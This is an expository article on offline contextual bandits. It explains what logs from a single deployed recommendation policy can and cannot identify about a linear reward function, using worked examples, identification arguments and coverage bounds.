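# What data from one deployed policy can and cannot reveal about a reward function

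## Learning rewards from the records of a policy already in use

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a learner chooses actions to earn reward without knowing beforehand how much reward each action will bring. It usually finds out by trying actions. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes the offline form, in which the learner has a fixed set of historical records from one or more earlier decision rules and cannot interact with the environment any further. It can use these records to fit a reward model, which estimates how much reward each action brings. When all the records come from a single rule, the model can be excellent for the actions that rule takes and badly wrong about others.

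*Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) uses a streaming service as an example. The service's home page has one prominent slot. Suppose the same rule has filled that slot for years, choosing a playlist for one visitor and a podcast for the next, and the company has logged who came, what the rule showed them and whether they played it. The company now wants a better rule and has this log to work with.

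### Contexts, actions and rewards

The *context* is the visitor and the circumstances of the visit, such as the hour and the day of the week. The *action* is the item placed in the slot. A *policy* is a rule for picking an action in each context, possibly with some randomness. The *baseline policy* is the one that was already in use and produced the log. It is also called the incumbent, the logging policy or the behaviour policy.

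The *reward* is whatever the company measures afterwards, in the simplest case 1 if the visitor plays the item and 0 if not. Any single reward depends partly on luck. The *expected reward* of an action in a context is the average reward over many visits of the same kind, so an expected reward of 0.3 means about three in ten such visitors play the item.

For each visit, the log contains the outcome of the item the rule chose and nothing about the thousands it passed over. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010), which discusses how Yahoo! might choose the news stories on its front page, stresses that a story nobody sees brings no feedback. Such problems are called *contextual bandits*, after the gambler at a row of slot machines (one-armed bandits) who learns only what the machine just played pays out.

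*Regret* is the expected reward lost by not choosing the best action. If the best item for a visitor has an expected reward of 0.7 and the policy shows an item with 0.5, the regret for that visit is 0.2. The policy's regret over a month is the sum over that month's visits. A log does not record regret directly, because regret depends on the expected reward of the best action, which the policy may never have taken.

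### The linear reward model

A service with thousands of items and millions of visitors cannot estimate a separate average reward for every pair of item and visitor, so it needs a way to apply what it learns about one item to others. The usual way is to describe each action in its context by a short list of numbers, called the *feature vector* and written φ. For example, φ could have three entries. The first is 1 if the item belongs to a genre the visitor often plays, the second is 1 if the item came out this month, and the third is 1 if the item lasts more than an hour. Each entry is otherwise 0.

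The linear model then supposes that each feature contributes a fixed amount to the expected reward. Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, write it as

y = ⟨θ*, φ⟩ + noise

where y is the reward that the company observes, θ* is a list of unknown weights, one for each feature, and the noise is a random disturbance that averages out to zero. The angle brackets stand for the inner product: multiply each feature by its weight and add up the results. The list θ* is the *reward parameter*. If it happened to be (0.4, 0.1, 0.2), then a short, older item in a favourite genre would have an expected reward of 0.4, and a new item in that genre lasting over an hour would have 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.7.

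The model is useful because the same θ* applies to every item and every visitor. Li and colleagues begin with a version in which each article has its own weights, which leaves no data for estimating the weights of an article that the site has never shown. With shared weights, the model can predict the reward of an item that first appeared on the home page this morning, because older items had some of the same features.

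Real rewards may not be linear in any list of features that a company writes down, so the linear model is a strong assumption. Under this assumption, each record provides information about many actions that the baseline never took. A more flexible model, in which features could combine in arbitrary ways, would let each record provide information about fewer of them. Switching to a richer model would therefore not by itself close any gap in knowledge that remains under the linear model.

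How does one get from a log to an estimate of θ*? Take any candidate list of weights θ. For each record the company can work out what reward those weights predict and compare it with the reward that followed. *Least squares* means taking the candidate for which the squared errors add up to the smallest total. In practice one adds a small penalty on large weights, which gives

θ̂ = the θ that minimises Σᵢ (yᵢ − ⟨θ, φᵢ⟩)² + λ‖θ‖²

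The sum runs over all the records, φᵢ and yᵢ are the feature vector and reward in record i, ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and λ is a small positive number that sets the size of the penalty. Statisticians call this regularised least squares or ridge regression. Both Li and colleagues and Kazerouni and colleagues use it.

The penalty guarantees that the formula returns exactly one list of weights, even when the log contains no information about some of them. For example, if no item in the log lasted more than an hour, the third feature is 0 in every record. Changing its weight then makes no prediction better or worse, so the penalty alone sets the estimate to zero. The output does not distinguish this estimate from one based on a million observations.

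### What a company can know about its own policy

Three kinds of knowledge are easy to confuse, and all three pass under the phrase "knowing how well the current policy does".

Suppose the streaming service's rule shows only short items in favourite genres, half of them new and half older. With the weights above, the new items have an expected reward of 0.5 and the older ones 0.4, so the baseline's average reward is 0.45. A company can get this single number from its accounts without looking at what the rule showed to whom.

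A log that records contexts, actions and rewards is enough to estimate rewards at a finer level, for each action the baseline takes with each kind of visitor it has served. For example, the reward might be 0.5 for one item and 0.4 for another. After some years, these estimates will be very good.

The full reward function gives the expected reward of every available action in every context, whether or not the baseline has ever taken that action. In the linear model, knowing this function is equivalent to knowing θ*, provided that the available actions collectively vary in every feature. The company needs the full reward function to find the best rule. In the example, the best item is new and more than an hour long, with an expected reward of 0.7, and nothing like it has ever been in the slot.

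Theoretical work on baselines does not always distinguish these, partly because some of them coincide in simple settings. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, treat the baseline as one fixed default action and use no contexts, so its average reward equals the reward of the action it takes. They first assume that the company knows this reward, which is reasonable for an option that has been in use for a long time. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, include contexts and assume only that the company knows the baseline's total expected reward up to any given moment. This is nearly the same as knowing the reward of each action, because subtracting the total up to Monday from the total up to Tuesday gives the expected reward for the time between.

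Kazerouni and colleagues assume that the company knows the expected reward of each action taken by its current policy, the baseline. They need an assumption like this because they study a company that wants to try new actions without ever falling too far behind the baseline, and the company can't measure how far behind it is without knowing what the baseline would have earned. They think the assumption is reasonable because a company usually has a large amount of data from its own policy.

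Every reward in the model comes from θ*, so one could object that if the company already knows the rewards, as assumed, it has nothing left to learn.

Kazerouni and colleagues reply at the end of their set-up that a good estimate of the baseline's rewards does not imply knowledge of θ*. The baseline policy generated all the data behind that estimate, and such data "may only provide a good estimate of θ* in a limited subspace". That subspace consists of every vector that one can build by scaling the logged feature vectors and adding them together. For the service that has only ever shown short items, the third entry, for length, is 0 in every logged vector and therefore in every vector built from them. The log can settle the weights for genre and novelty but not the weight for length. The remark appears almost word for word in the version published in 2017 at NIPS, a machine-learning conference.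 Kazerouni and colleagues give no proof, but one takes only a few lines of linear algebra.

The word "may" is needed in that sentence because, if the baseline had varied its choices widely enough, one could estimate all the weights from its log, and the subspace would not be limited. The simulation in the same paper is near the opposite extreme. It has 100 fixed actions with four features each, and the baseline always earns the reward of the tenth best action. A policy that always takes that one action produces the same four feature values in every record, so its log, however long, determines only one combination of the four weights.

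Kazerouni and colleagues make another statement that sounds like the remark but means something different. Their first algorithm, which switches between new actions and the baseline's, does not update the estimate of θ* after a baseline action. They reason that the action's reward is known in advance, so repeating it provides no new information. Repeating it does add nothing, but the known rewards carry information about θ*, since each one is an equation that the weights must satisfy. The algorithm ignores this information mainly to keep the analysis simple, as they acknowledge. Their second algorithm, for companies that do not know their baseline's rewards, learns from every record. Lin, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Stochastic Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, apply the model to a farmer choosing seed, and adopt both the assumption that the baseline's rewards are known and the first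 algorithm's way of updating. A reader who sees only that version could easily conclude that a farmer's own records are useless for learning θ*, which is more than the remark supports.

### Why there is often no other data

The obvious remedy is to show some visitors something else. The most obvious reason not to is that it can lose the company money. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023), which reports live experiments on a large short-video platform, found that recommending content of less certain appeal often lowers user engagement in the short term. Wu and colleagues illustrate the dilemma with a fictional company, Zonlex, whose best engineers have spent years on its website's content. The manager suspects that better content exists but cannot afford to lose more than 10% of revenue at any moment, and standard learning algorithms experiment most heavily at the start, when they have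 the least information.

The case against experimenting is stronger where health or physical safety is at stake, and Chen and colleagues list clinical trials and autonomous systems among the areas where collecting data is costly or dangerous. Even in recommendation, learning by live trial is often unsafe early on and repeatedly updating a policy is expensive to engineer, according to Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues (2025) in *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning*. They also point out that data can be missing for reasons other than caution. Catalogues grow, and a policy that can choose only among last year's songs leaves no record of this year's.

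Logging with a good policy also has a statistical advantage. Douglas and colleagues simulated a service with 10,000 items and estimated the value of a policy that chose among the ten best. A thousand records from a policy that favoured promising items gave as accurate an estimate as 100,000 records from one that picked items at random. This advantage depends on the new policy staying close to what the old one already did, and the thousand records are of little help in learning about the other 9,990 items.

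In *The Flat Rental Puzzle*, Cho and Rust (2010) studied a car-rental firm that charged the same for old cars as for new ones. The firm was highly profitable, with an average pre-tax return of 50% on the cars they analysed. It kept detailed records of individual contracts, but the records Cho and Rust had included no discounts on older cars, so they could not show how customers would respond to one. The firm had once tried a 20% discount but stopped because too many customers were choosing the older cars, and it had no usable data from that trial. Cho and Rust persuaded it to try again at four locations for five months. Cutting prices by an average of 13% on cars over two years old quadrupled the revenue from those cars, which more than made up for a 16% fall in revenue from newer ones. Five months was too short to settle the firm's other worry, that older cars would slowly damage its reputation,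 but the experiment showed an effect on revenue that the firm could have measured years earlier and that no number of contracts at its usual prices would have revealed.

Individuals do the same. When a strike closed part of the London Underground, many commuters had to find another way to work. Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2017), in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, found that some of them never went back to their old route. They had made the old journey often enough to know exactly how long it took. The effect was stronger in areas where the Underground map distorts distances more, so misinformation played a part, but the time and effort of searching for a better route do not seem enough to explain why so many had not found one earlier.

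How much can the records of one deployed policy reveal about the rewards of actions it never takes, and what else does learning the rest require?

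## Why a perfect fit to the baseline leaves the reward parameters open

Kazerouni and colleagues remarked that a baseline's data may give a good estimate of θ* only in a limited subspace. Their remark concerns a kind of data that leaves some weights undetermined however many records the company has. Statisticians say that such data do not *identify* those weights.

### What it means for data to identify a quantity

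If the baseline had run forever, the company would know exactly how often each context, action and reward occur together. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, defines identification in terms of what one could learn from unlimited data of the kind one has. Two values of a parameter are *observationally equivalent* if both are compatible with all of that knowledge, and a parameter is identified if no two different values are observationally equivalent. The kind of data limits what even an unlimited amount can reveal. In Lewbel's example, an experimenter chooses the temperature at which to run each trial. Endless trials give the distribution of outcomes at every temperature the equipment can reach, but not at temperatures beyond its range, such as a million degrees.

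For the streaming service, a quantity is identified if it takes the same value under every θ that is consistent with unlimited records of the baseline. Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, extend the definition to anything one might want to learn, not only θ* itself. The whole list of weights, a single weight and the expected reward of one action can each be considered separately, and one may be identified when another is not. Basse and Bojinov also quote the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who coined the term "identifiability" in 1949 and wanted to separate the errors of finite samples from the "limits to which inference even from an infinite number of observations is subject".

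### The proof

Call the subspace built from the logged feature vectors the *explored subspace*, or S for short. Let v be any vector orthogonal to S, meaning that its inner product with every vector in S is zero. Then for every feature vector φ in the log

⟨θ* + v, φ⟩ = ⟨θ*, φ⟩ + ⟨v, φ⟩ = ⟨θ*, φ⟩

So θ* and θ* + v give every logged action the same expected reward. The noise and the baseline's rule for picking actions are also the same, so the two parameters generate logs with exactly the same distribution, and no amount of such logs can distinguish them. *Double Descent* (Christensen, 2024) states that any parameter can be split into a part inside S and a part orthogonal to S, and that the distribution of the data depends only on the part inside.

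Conversely, any change to θ* that is not orthogonal to S alters the expected reward of at least one logged feature vector, so enough records will reveal it. Unlimited baseline data therefore narrow θ* down to the set of all θ* + v with v orthogonal to S, but no further.

*Nonlinear fiscal multiplier controlling for policy and economic regimes* (2026), which estimates the effects of government spending, gives the general rule for linear models. For rewards, the rule means that the data identify an action's expected reward exactly when its feature vector lies in S. The baseline need not have taken the action. For example, if it has only ever played (1, 1), its log also determines the expected reward of (1.1, 1.1).

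### An example with two features

Suppose the service describes each item by two numbers, one for how well it matches what the visitor has played before and one for how popular it is this week. The baseline always plays an item with features (1, 1), and its average reward is 0.8. It has never played two other available items: a close match that nobody else is playing, with features (1.5, 0), and a hit unrelated to the visitor's tastes, with features (0, 1.5).

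The log gives one equation in two unknown weights, θ₁ + θ₂ = 0.8. If the true weights are θ* = (0.6, 0.2), then (0.2, 0.6) also satisfies the equation, because it differs from θ* by (−0.4, 0.4), which is orthogonal to the equation's coefficient vector (1, 1).

| Weights | Played: (1, 1) | Untried: (1.5, 0) | Untried: (0, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth (0.6, 0.2) | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Rival (0.2, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
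| Minimum-norm fit (0.4, 0.4) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The truth and the rival differ on which untried item is better than the baseline's and which is much worse. A billion more plays of (1, 1) would give the 0.8 to more decimal places but would not resolve this difference.

### How the fitting method supplies the missing number

Software that fits a linear model usually returns one list of weights anyway. A common choice is the *minimum-norm* fit, the list with the smallest sum of squared weights among all those that fit the data best. Here it is (0.4, 0.4). This fit is unique and always lies in S because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, adding a component orthogonal to S increases that sum without improving the fit.

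Ridge regression gives nearly the same estimate. With 10,000 records averaging exactly 0.8 and λ = 1, it gives both weights as 0.39998, and as λ shrinks towards zero the estimate tends to the minimum-norm fit. Gradient descent, which starts from a guess and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce the error, also ends there if the guess is zero. Christensen shows that from any other starting point, the part of the guess orthogonal to S does not change. In the example, gradient descent fits the log perfectly from both (0.5, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.5), but it ends at the truth from the first and at the rival from the second.

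The prediction of 0.6 for each untried item comes from the convention of choosing the minimum-norm fit, and it depends on the units of the features. Christensen warns that the ridge penalty makes little sense unless the features are on a common scale. If the service multiplied its popularity scores by ten, the baseline's item would become (1, 10) and the two untried items (1.5, 0) and (0, 15). The minimum-norm fit would then predict about 0.01 for the close match and 1.19 for the hit, even though the items, visitors and rewards had not changed.

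A Bayesian analyst, who starts with a probability distribution over θ and updates it on the data, faces the same problem. Christensen points out that, given the explored part of the parameter, the data do not change the distribution of the unexplored part. The Bayesian at least makes the assumption explicit, while it is easier to overlook in a formula. For example, in *Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Bandits*, Chandak, Kitamura and Tan (2026) assume for their analysis that the offline records cover every direction, and note that one can otherwise add a small regularisation term. The term makes the calculation possible but adds no information about θ*.

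The default, the minimum-norm fit, can still be a good guess. In *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) studied models with more weights than records, where a perfect fit always leaves many directions open. They found that the minimum-norm fit can predict very well when the true weights line up with the directions in which the features vary most. A company with only a baseline log cannot check whether this condition holds in the directions the log leaves out.

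### When the baseline varies a little

Real policies rarely repeat one feature vector exactly. Suppose the baseline's items vary by a distance of 0.01 either way along the direction (1, −1), so that half the logged vectors are about (1.007, 0.993) and half are about (0.993, 1.007). These two vectors span the whole plane, so strictly speaking the data now identify θ*.

How well does a finite log estimate it? Take 10,000 records and noise with a standard deviation of 1, which is plausible if the reward is hours of listening rather than a play or no play. The standard error, the typical size of the estimate's error over repeated logs, is the noise divided by the square root of the number of records and by the size of the features along the direction in question:

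along (1, −1): 1 / (100 × 0.01) = 1

along (1, 1): 1 / (100 × 1.414) ≈ 0.007

The truth and the rival are only 0.57 apart along (1, −1), so an estimate with a standard error of 1 can hardly distinguish them. More records now reduce the error, but slowly. Reducing it to 0.1 takes a million records from this baseline. A baseline that varied its items by 0.1 instead of 0.01 would need only the original 10,000.

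Economists speak of *weak identification* when data barely identify a quantity. Lewbel quotes a 1983 conjecture by Denis Sargan that an almost unidentifiable model behaves, in finite samples, much like an unidentifiable one. Lewbel reserves the term "weak identification" for cases where the usual formulas also misstate how imprecise the estimate is, and calls a case like this one, where the formulas correctly give a large error, multicollinearity. Both problems depend on the sample size, so a log that is inadequate at one size may be adequate at a hundred times that size.

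Ridge regression hides the difficulty. Along each direction, it multiplies the ordinary least-squares estimate by s/(s + λ), where s is the sum of the squared feature values along that direction. In the example, s is 20,000 along (1, 1) but only 1 along (1, −1). With λ = 1, the estimate keeps nearly all of its value along (1, 1) but only half along (1, −1), so over many logs it averages (0.5, 0.3) instead of (0.6, 0.2). With λ = 100, it keeps about 1% along (1, −1), where its standard error is only 0.01, so it is near (0.4, 0.4) for every log. If ten analysts used this penalty on separate logs, they would all estimate the close match's reward at about 0.6 because of the penalty, although the true reward is 0.9.

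### Why held-out accuracy gives no warning

The standard way to check a fitted model is to hold out some records, fit the model to the rest and measure how well it predicts the held-out ones. This check can't detect the problem if the held-out records also come from the baseline. When the baseline plays only (1, 1), the true parameters, the rival and the minimum-norm fit all give the same prediction for every held-out record, so their errors are identical.

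With the slight variation, the truth and the rival predict rewards only 0.0057 apart on each logged item. This changes the average squared error by about 0.00003, while the noise alone contributes 1. Over 10,000 held-out records, the chance variation in the measured change is more than three times as large as the change itself. Using held-out records to choose λ does not help either. Hastie and colleagues prove that this way of tuning ridge regression is close to optimal for large samples, but their result is about predicting new cases drawn from the same distribution as the old ones.

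*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) documents the same pattern in much larger systems. Training procedures for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and clinical risk prediction could each produce many models that performed equally well on held-out data but behaved very differently in deployment. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) proposes to measure the problem by the share of possible models that fit the data but disagree with one another on data from elsewhere.

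An unexplored direction differs from two more familiar faults, sampling noise and a wrong model class. Collecting more records reduces sampling noise but not the error along an unexplored direction. A wrong model class contains no θ with the right expected rewards, for example because match and popularity matter only in combination. The class in the two-feature example does contain the truth, yet the gap remains. A log with varied actions may expose a wrong class through errors that follow a pattern. An unexplored direction leaves no such pattern, but the company can find it without looking at any rewards, by calculating s for each direction in the logged features (technically, the eigenvalues of the matrix Σφφᵀ). A direction with s = 0 is unexplored, and one with a very small s is nearly so.

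### The argument and what would defeat it

One can now set out the case against relying on a baseline log as an argument from four premises.

1. The data come only from the baseline.
2. The baseline's feature vectors span only part of the feature space.
3. The model class allows rewards to differ outside that part while agreeing inside it.
4. The new policy takes actions whose feature vectors lie partly outside it.

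If all four premises hold, some parameter settings fit the log equally well but assign different rewards to actions the new policy would take. No amount of baseline data can then determine how good those actions are. Each premise can fail, and in practice they often do.

The company may have other data, such as records from an earlier rule, another country or a small trial. A small number of records can be enough. If the reward is binary (play or no play), showing the close match to twenty visitors would almost always be enough to tell an expected reward of 0.9 from one of 0.3. Records from elsewhere help only to the extent that the same θ* applies there, and listeners in another country may care more about popularity.

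A baseline that never experiments can still explore, because the same rule produces different feature vectors for different visitors. Suppose that at weekends the best available item has features (1, 0.5) and earns 0.7. Subtracting this from the weekday equation gives 0.1 for half a unit of popularity, so the weights must be 0.6 and 0.2. Lewbel describes a notion, *generic identification*, that comes close to assuming such variation always occurs. The weights are generically identified if nature draws the distribution of the features at random and the chance of drawing one confined to a subspace is zero.

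However, a policy does not choose items at random. A rule that always balances match against popularity would show items such as (0.7, 0.7) on quiet days and (1.3, 1.3) on busy ones, which all lie on one line. Lewbel lists this kind of exact relation between features, called perfect collinearity, among the common reasons identification fails. Even without an exact relation, the variation may be as small as the 0.01 above.

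If the company already knew that match counts three times as much as popularity, the log would determine both parameters, since only (0.6, 0.2) has that ratio and adds up to 0.8. Weaker knowledge only narrows the range. For example, if the company knew that every item's expected reward lies between 0 and 1, the close match's expected reward could still be anywhere from 0.2 to 1. The company might also reason that its engineers would not have chosen the baseline if something much better had been available, which is an assumption about the engineers. Such an assumption may be sound, but the log cannot test it when the company uses it to choose between parameters that fit the log equally well. In that case, the company should be no more confident in the answer than in the assumption.

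A company that moves only from (1, 1) to (1.1, 1.1) stays in an explored direction and can rely on the predicted 0.88, because every parameter that fits the log gives that number. If all the available actions lie in the explored subspace, the unidentified part of θ* has no practical effect. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (2026), which deals with rewards that change over time, relies on this. Parameters that give the same rewards for a maximal set of linearly independent actions give the same rewards for every action, and the parameter itself "need not be identifiable outside the action span".

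The data can even identify the value of a policy without identifying the value of its parts. A policy that chooses between (1.5, 0) and (0, 1.5) with equal probability has average features (0.75, 0.75). These lie on the explored line, so the policy's average reward is 0.6 under the true parameters, the rival parameters and any others that fit the data. The company would know this policy's average reward but not which of the two items to drop.

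A similar distinction applies when actions affect later states. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Instrumental Variables in Confounded Markov Decision Processes* (2022) considers a baseline that visits every state except one. Its data contain nothing about the reward in that state, so they cannot determine the value of starting there under any policy. They can still identify the value of the best policy if they cover the path that policy takes.

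### Models that are not linear

The linear model makes extrapolation look easier than it usually is. Suppose the baseline has shown items lasting between 20 and 30 minutes, and the expected reward is a linear function of length. Data at two different lengths are then enough to determine the line, including the expected reward of a 90-minute item. If the expected reward could instead follow any smooth curve, the company could conclude nothing definite about a 90-minute item from the same records.

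Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, state that without further assumptions, data do not identify an expected outcome at inputs outside the *support*, roughly the region where observations occur. In the two-feature example, even (1.1, 1.1) becomes uncertain under a flexible model, although it lies on the explored line, because the baseline has only been at one point on that line. Pfister and Bühlmann group the assumptions that can help into three kinds: a fixed formula such as a line or polynomial, a general property such as smoothness or a repeating pattern, and knowledge of the mechanism, such as a physical law. For the first kind, *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020) gives a condition that amounts to the one for linear features. If the reward is a weighted sum of known functions that are linearly independent on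 the observed inputs, then two such sums that agree on those inputs agree everywhere.

For richer function classes, one can define the counterpart of an unexplored direction without geometry. *Bellman Eluder Dimension* (2021) defines a new point as independent of the points already seen if the class contains two functions that nearly agree on all the old points but differ substantially at the new one. The *eluder dimension* is the length of the longest sequence in which every point is independent of those before it. *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (2013), which introduced the idea, illustrates it with a class in which exactly one of n actions gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0. A model that always predicts 0 is right about every action but one, yet finding the rewarded action can take about n attempts because each failure rules out only the action tried.

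When several fits match the data equally well, a neural network's design and training also affect which one it reaches. *Improving predictions by nonlinear regression models from outlying input data* (2020) compares networks with three different activation functions (the simple curves from which a network builds its output), trained on 100 noisy points. Their predictions were very similar within the range of the training data and quite different outside it. Hastie and colleagues describe how some very large networks change so little in training that they behave like linear models with more weights than records, and gradient descent then takes them to a minimum-norm fit. The features in that linear model depend on the network's architecture and random starting weights, so these also influence its predictions where it has no data.

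Theoretical work often avoids this complication by holding the features fixed. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) take φ from a language model with its last layer removed and study only the weights placed on top. They note that in practice training can change the features too. A company whose training does this can still calculate s for each direction once training is over, but the result applies only to the features from that run. Another run on the same log could give identical features to two items that had different features in the first.

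## What accuracy on the baseline's data implies for other policies

A company usually wants to know whether a particular new policy would earn more than the current one, which rarely requires knowing all of θ*. Depending on the new policy, the company may be able to calculate the difference exactly from the baseline log, only put bounds on it, or do neither.

### Policy values that the log determines

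In the linear model, a policy's value (its average reward) is the inner product of θ* with its average feature vector, c. As with single actions, the log therefore determines the value if and only if c lies in the explored subspace S. If c has a nonzero component v orthogonal to S, adding tv to θ* changes the policy's value by t‖v‖² without changing any logged reward. Since t can be any number, the log alone puts no limit on the value.

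For example, the even mix of the close match (1.5, 0) and the unrelated hit (0, 1.5) is worth 0.6, while the baseline earns 0.8. The company can therefore reject the mix without trying it, even though it doesn't know either item's reward.

To rank two actions, the company needs only the difference between their feature vectors to lie in S. Take two more untried items, with features (1, 0) and (1.3, 0.3). Their difference, (0.3, 0.3), is worth 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The items earn 0.6 and 0.84 under the true weights and 0.2 and 0.44 under the rival weights, but the second item is always better by 0.24.

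The same holds for whole policies. Suppose two new policies both give a tenth of visitors an item lasting more than an hour, which the baseline never does. The unknown weight on length adds the same amount to both policies' values, so it cancels when the company compares them. It remains when the company compares either policy with the baseline, so the company might learn which new policy is better without learning whether either beats the baseline.

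### Limits on what the log leaves open

When the log does not identify a value, outside knowledge can still limit it to a range. Suppose every expected reward lies between 0 and 1. The expected rewards for the close match and the hit are 1.5θ₁ and 1.5θ₂, and θ₁ + θ₂ = 0.8, so they add up to 1.2. Since neither can exceed 1, each must be between 0.2 and 1.

This interval can be enough for a decision. Suppose a policy plays the close match three times in four and the hit otherwise. If the close match earns x, the policy's value is 0.75x + 0.25(1.2 − x) = 0.3 + 0.5x, which runs from 0.4 to 0.8 as x runs from 0.2 to 1.0. The policy cannot beat the baseline for any x in this range. Only a policy that favours one of the items more strongly could beat it, and that policy could also do much worse.

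Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, derive intervals for a new policy's value without assuming a linear model. They split that value into the contribution of choices that the baseline sometimes makes for similar visitors, which the log identifies, and the contribution of choices it never makes for them. For example, suppose the identified part contributes 0.5 to the average reward, and on the remaining 20% of visits the new policy shows items that the baseline would never have shown. With rewards between 0 and 1, the unidentified part contributes between 0 and 0.2, so the policy's value is between 0.5 and 0.7. More records would make the estimate of 0.5 more precise, but the interval would still be 0.2 wide. Economists call such limits Manski bounds.

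To narrow the interval, Khan and colleagues assume that similar visitors respond similarly. Specifically, an item's expected reward differs between two visitors by at most L times the distance between them. If an item earns 0.6 with the nearest visitors who have seen it, and L is 0.5, then a visitor at a distance of 0.4 has an expected reward between 0.4 and 0.8. They prove that, under this assumption, even unlimited baseline data would not support a narrower interval than theirs.

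The result depends on L, which the data can only partly check. A log can show that L is too small for the actions it contains, but not that the same L holds for other actions. Khan and colleagues tested their intervals on 1,299 observations from a standard data set about yeast, where an action is a guess at one of four classes and a correct guess earns 1. The simulated baseline never made a guess that the new policy would make with probability below 5%. With L = 1, the rewards estimated for the baseline's guesses nearly always violated the assumption once a log had 2,000 records, so the method gave no interval. With L = 3, the interval contained the true value, to within 0.01, in 65% of logs with 1,000 records and 97% of logs with 10,000. Intervals that assumed only that rewards lie between 0 and 1 did so in 75% and 99% of logs.

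Bounds that assume smoothness also need more data. With d numbers describing each visitor, Khan and colleagues prove that the squared error in the limits of the interval can shrink no faster than n^(−2/(d+2)), where n is the number of records. With the eight numbers in the yeast data, halving that error takes about 32 times as many records, compared with twice as many for the simple bounds.

### What "coverage" can mean

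Researchers use the word "coverage" for several conditions, which require different degrees of trust in the reward model.

*Support* means the baseline sometimes takes the action in the given context. If the service shows a 90-minute podcast to 1% of commuters, it can average those commuters' responses and needs no reward model.

An action is in the *span* of the logged data if its feature vector is a linear combination of logged feature vectors. The untried item (1.1, 1.1) is in the span, but the prediction for it is reliable only if rewards are linear in the two features.

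*Distributional coverage* compares how often the new policy and the baseline take each action. A baseline that splits the slot evenly between a playlist and a podcast gives good coverage of a policy that splits it 60 to 40. The company doesn't need to assume anything about the shape of the reward function, only to know that its reward model, whether a line or a neural network, is accurate on average over the baseline's data.

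Support and span either hold or fail, while distributional coverage is a matter of degree. For example, the 90-minute podcast has support, but a policy that shows it to every commuter has poor distributional coverage.

### How errors grow when the policy changes

A short calculation shows how much the degree of coverage matters. For each combination of context and action, let p be its share of the baseline's visits, q its share under the new policy, and e the model's error, meaning the predicted reward minus the true expected reward. The error in the new policy's value is the sum of q·e over all combinations. Multiplying and dividing each term by √p gives

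Σ q·e = Σ (√p·e)(q/√p) ≤ √(Σ p·e²) × √(Σ q²/p)

The last step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the sum of products of two lists is at most the product of the lists' lengths. The first factor on the right is the root-mean-square error on the baseline's data. The second equals √(1 + χ²), where

χ² = Σ (q − p)²/p

is the *chi-squared divergence*, a measure of how far the new policy's choices are from the baseline's. Replacing e by −e gives the same limit in the other direction, so

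|error in the new policy's value| ≤ baseline error × √(1 + χ²)

When an even split changes to 60 to 40, χ² is 0.04 and the error grows by at most 2%. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) applies this change of measure to language models and calls its measure of coverage an amplification factor. If the new policy takes an action that the baseline never takes, q is positive where p is zero, so χ² is infinite and the calculation gives no finite bound on the error.

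Without further assumptions, no smaller factor would always be enough. Suppose there is one context, the baseline takes a certain action 1% of the time, and the new policy always takes it. Then Σ q²/p is 1/0.01 = 100 and the factor is 10. A model that is wrong by 0.5 about this action and right about everything else has an average squared error of 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025 on the baseline's data. The square root of that is 0.05, and the model's error in the new policy's value is 0.5, which is 10 times as large.

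This fault would be hard to detect from an overall accuracy score. If the reward is play or no play, chance alone can add as much as 0.25 to the average squared error, a hundred times what the fault adds. It would be easy to detect from the records of the action itself, since 10,000 visits include about 100 with this action, and their average reward has a standard error of at most 0.05. A company that checks each action separately can therefore learn much more than the bound suggests, provided the baseline sometimes takes the action.

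In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) use the term "error-regret mismatch" for a reward model that has low error on its data but leads to a policy with large regret. They also prove that a sufficiently low error guarantees low regret. The calculation above indicates how low is sufficient. Keeping the error on the 1% action below 0.05 requires a baseline error below 0.005. For an action that the baseline takes once in a million visits, the baseline error must be below 0.00005, and for an action the baseline never takes, no positive error is low enough.

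Some work measures distributional coverage by the largest value of q/p instead of by χ², but the largest ratio can make coverage look worse than it is. *Off-Policy Fitted Q-Evaluation with Differentiable Function Approximators* (2022) gives the example of two bell curves with the same spread and different centres, for which q/p has no maximum but χ² is finite. If the new policy shifts the average length of playlists by one standard deviation, the factor √(1 + χ²) is only 1.65, but a shift of three standard deviations raises it to 90.

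### The bound for a linear model

The chi-squared bound treats every action as separate, so it gives no limit for the untried item (1.1, 1.1), whose reward the linear model determines exactly. A linear model cannot make an arbitrary error on each action. Its error on an action with features φ is δ·φ, where δ is the estimated parameter minus θ*. Let M be the average of φφᵀ over the baseline's data. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality now gives

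|c·δ| ≤ √(δᵀMδ) × √(cᵀM⁻¹c)

The first factor is again the root-mean-square baseline error, and the second replaces √(1 + χ²). Because the formula contains the inverse of M, it gives large weight to directions in which the baseline's features are small. If some direction is unexplored, M has no inverse, but the bound still holds for any c in S if one inverts M only within S.

For the baseline whose items vary by 0.01 along the direction (1, −1), M is 0.0001 along that direction and 2 along (1, 1).

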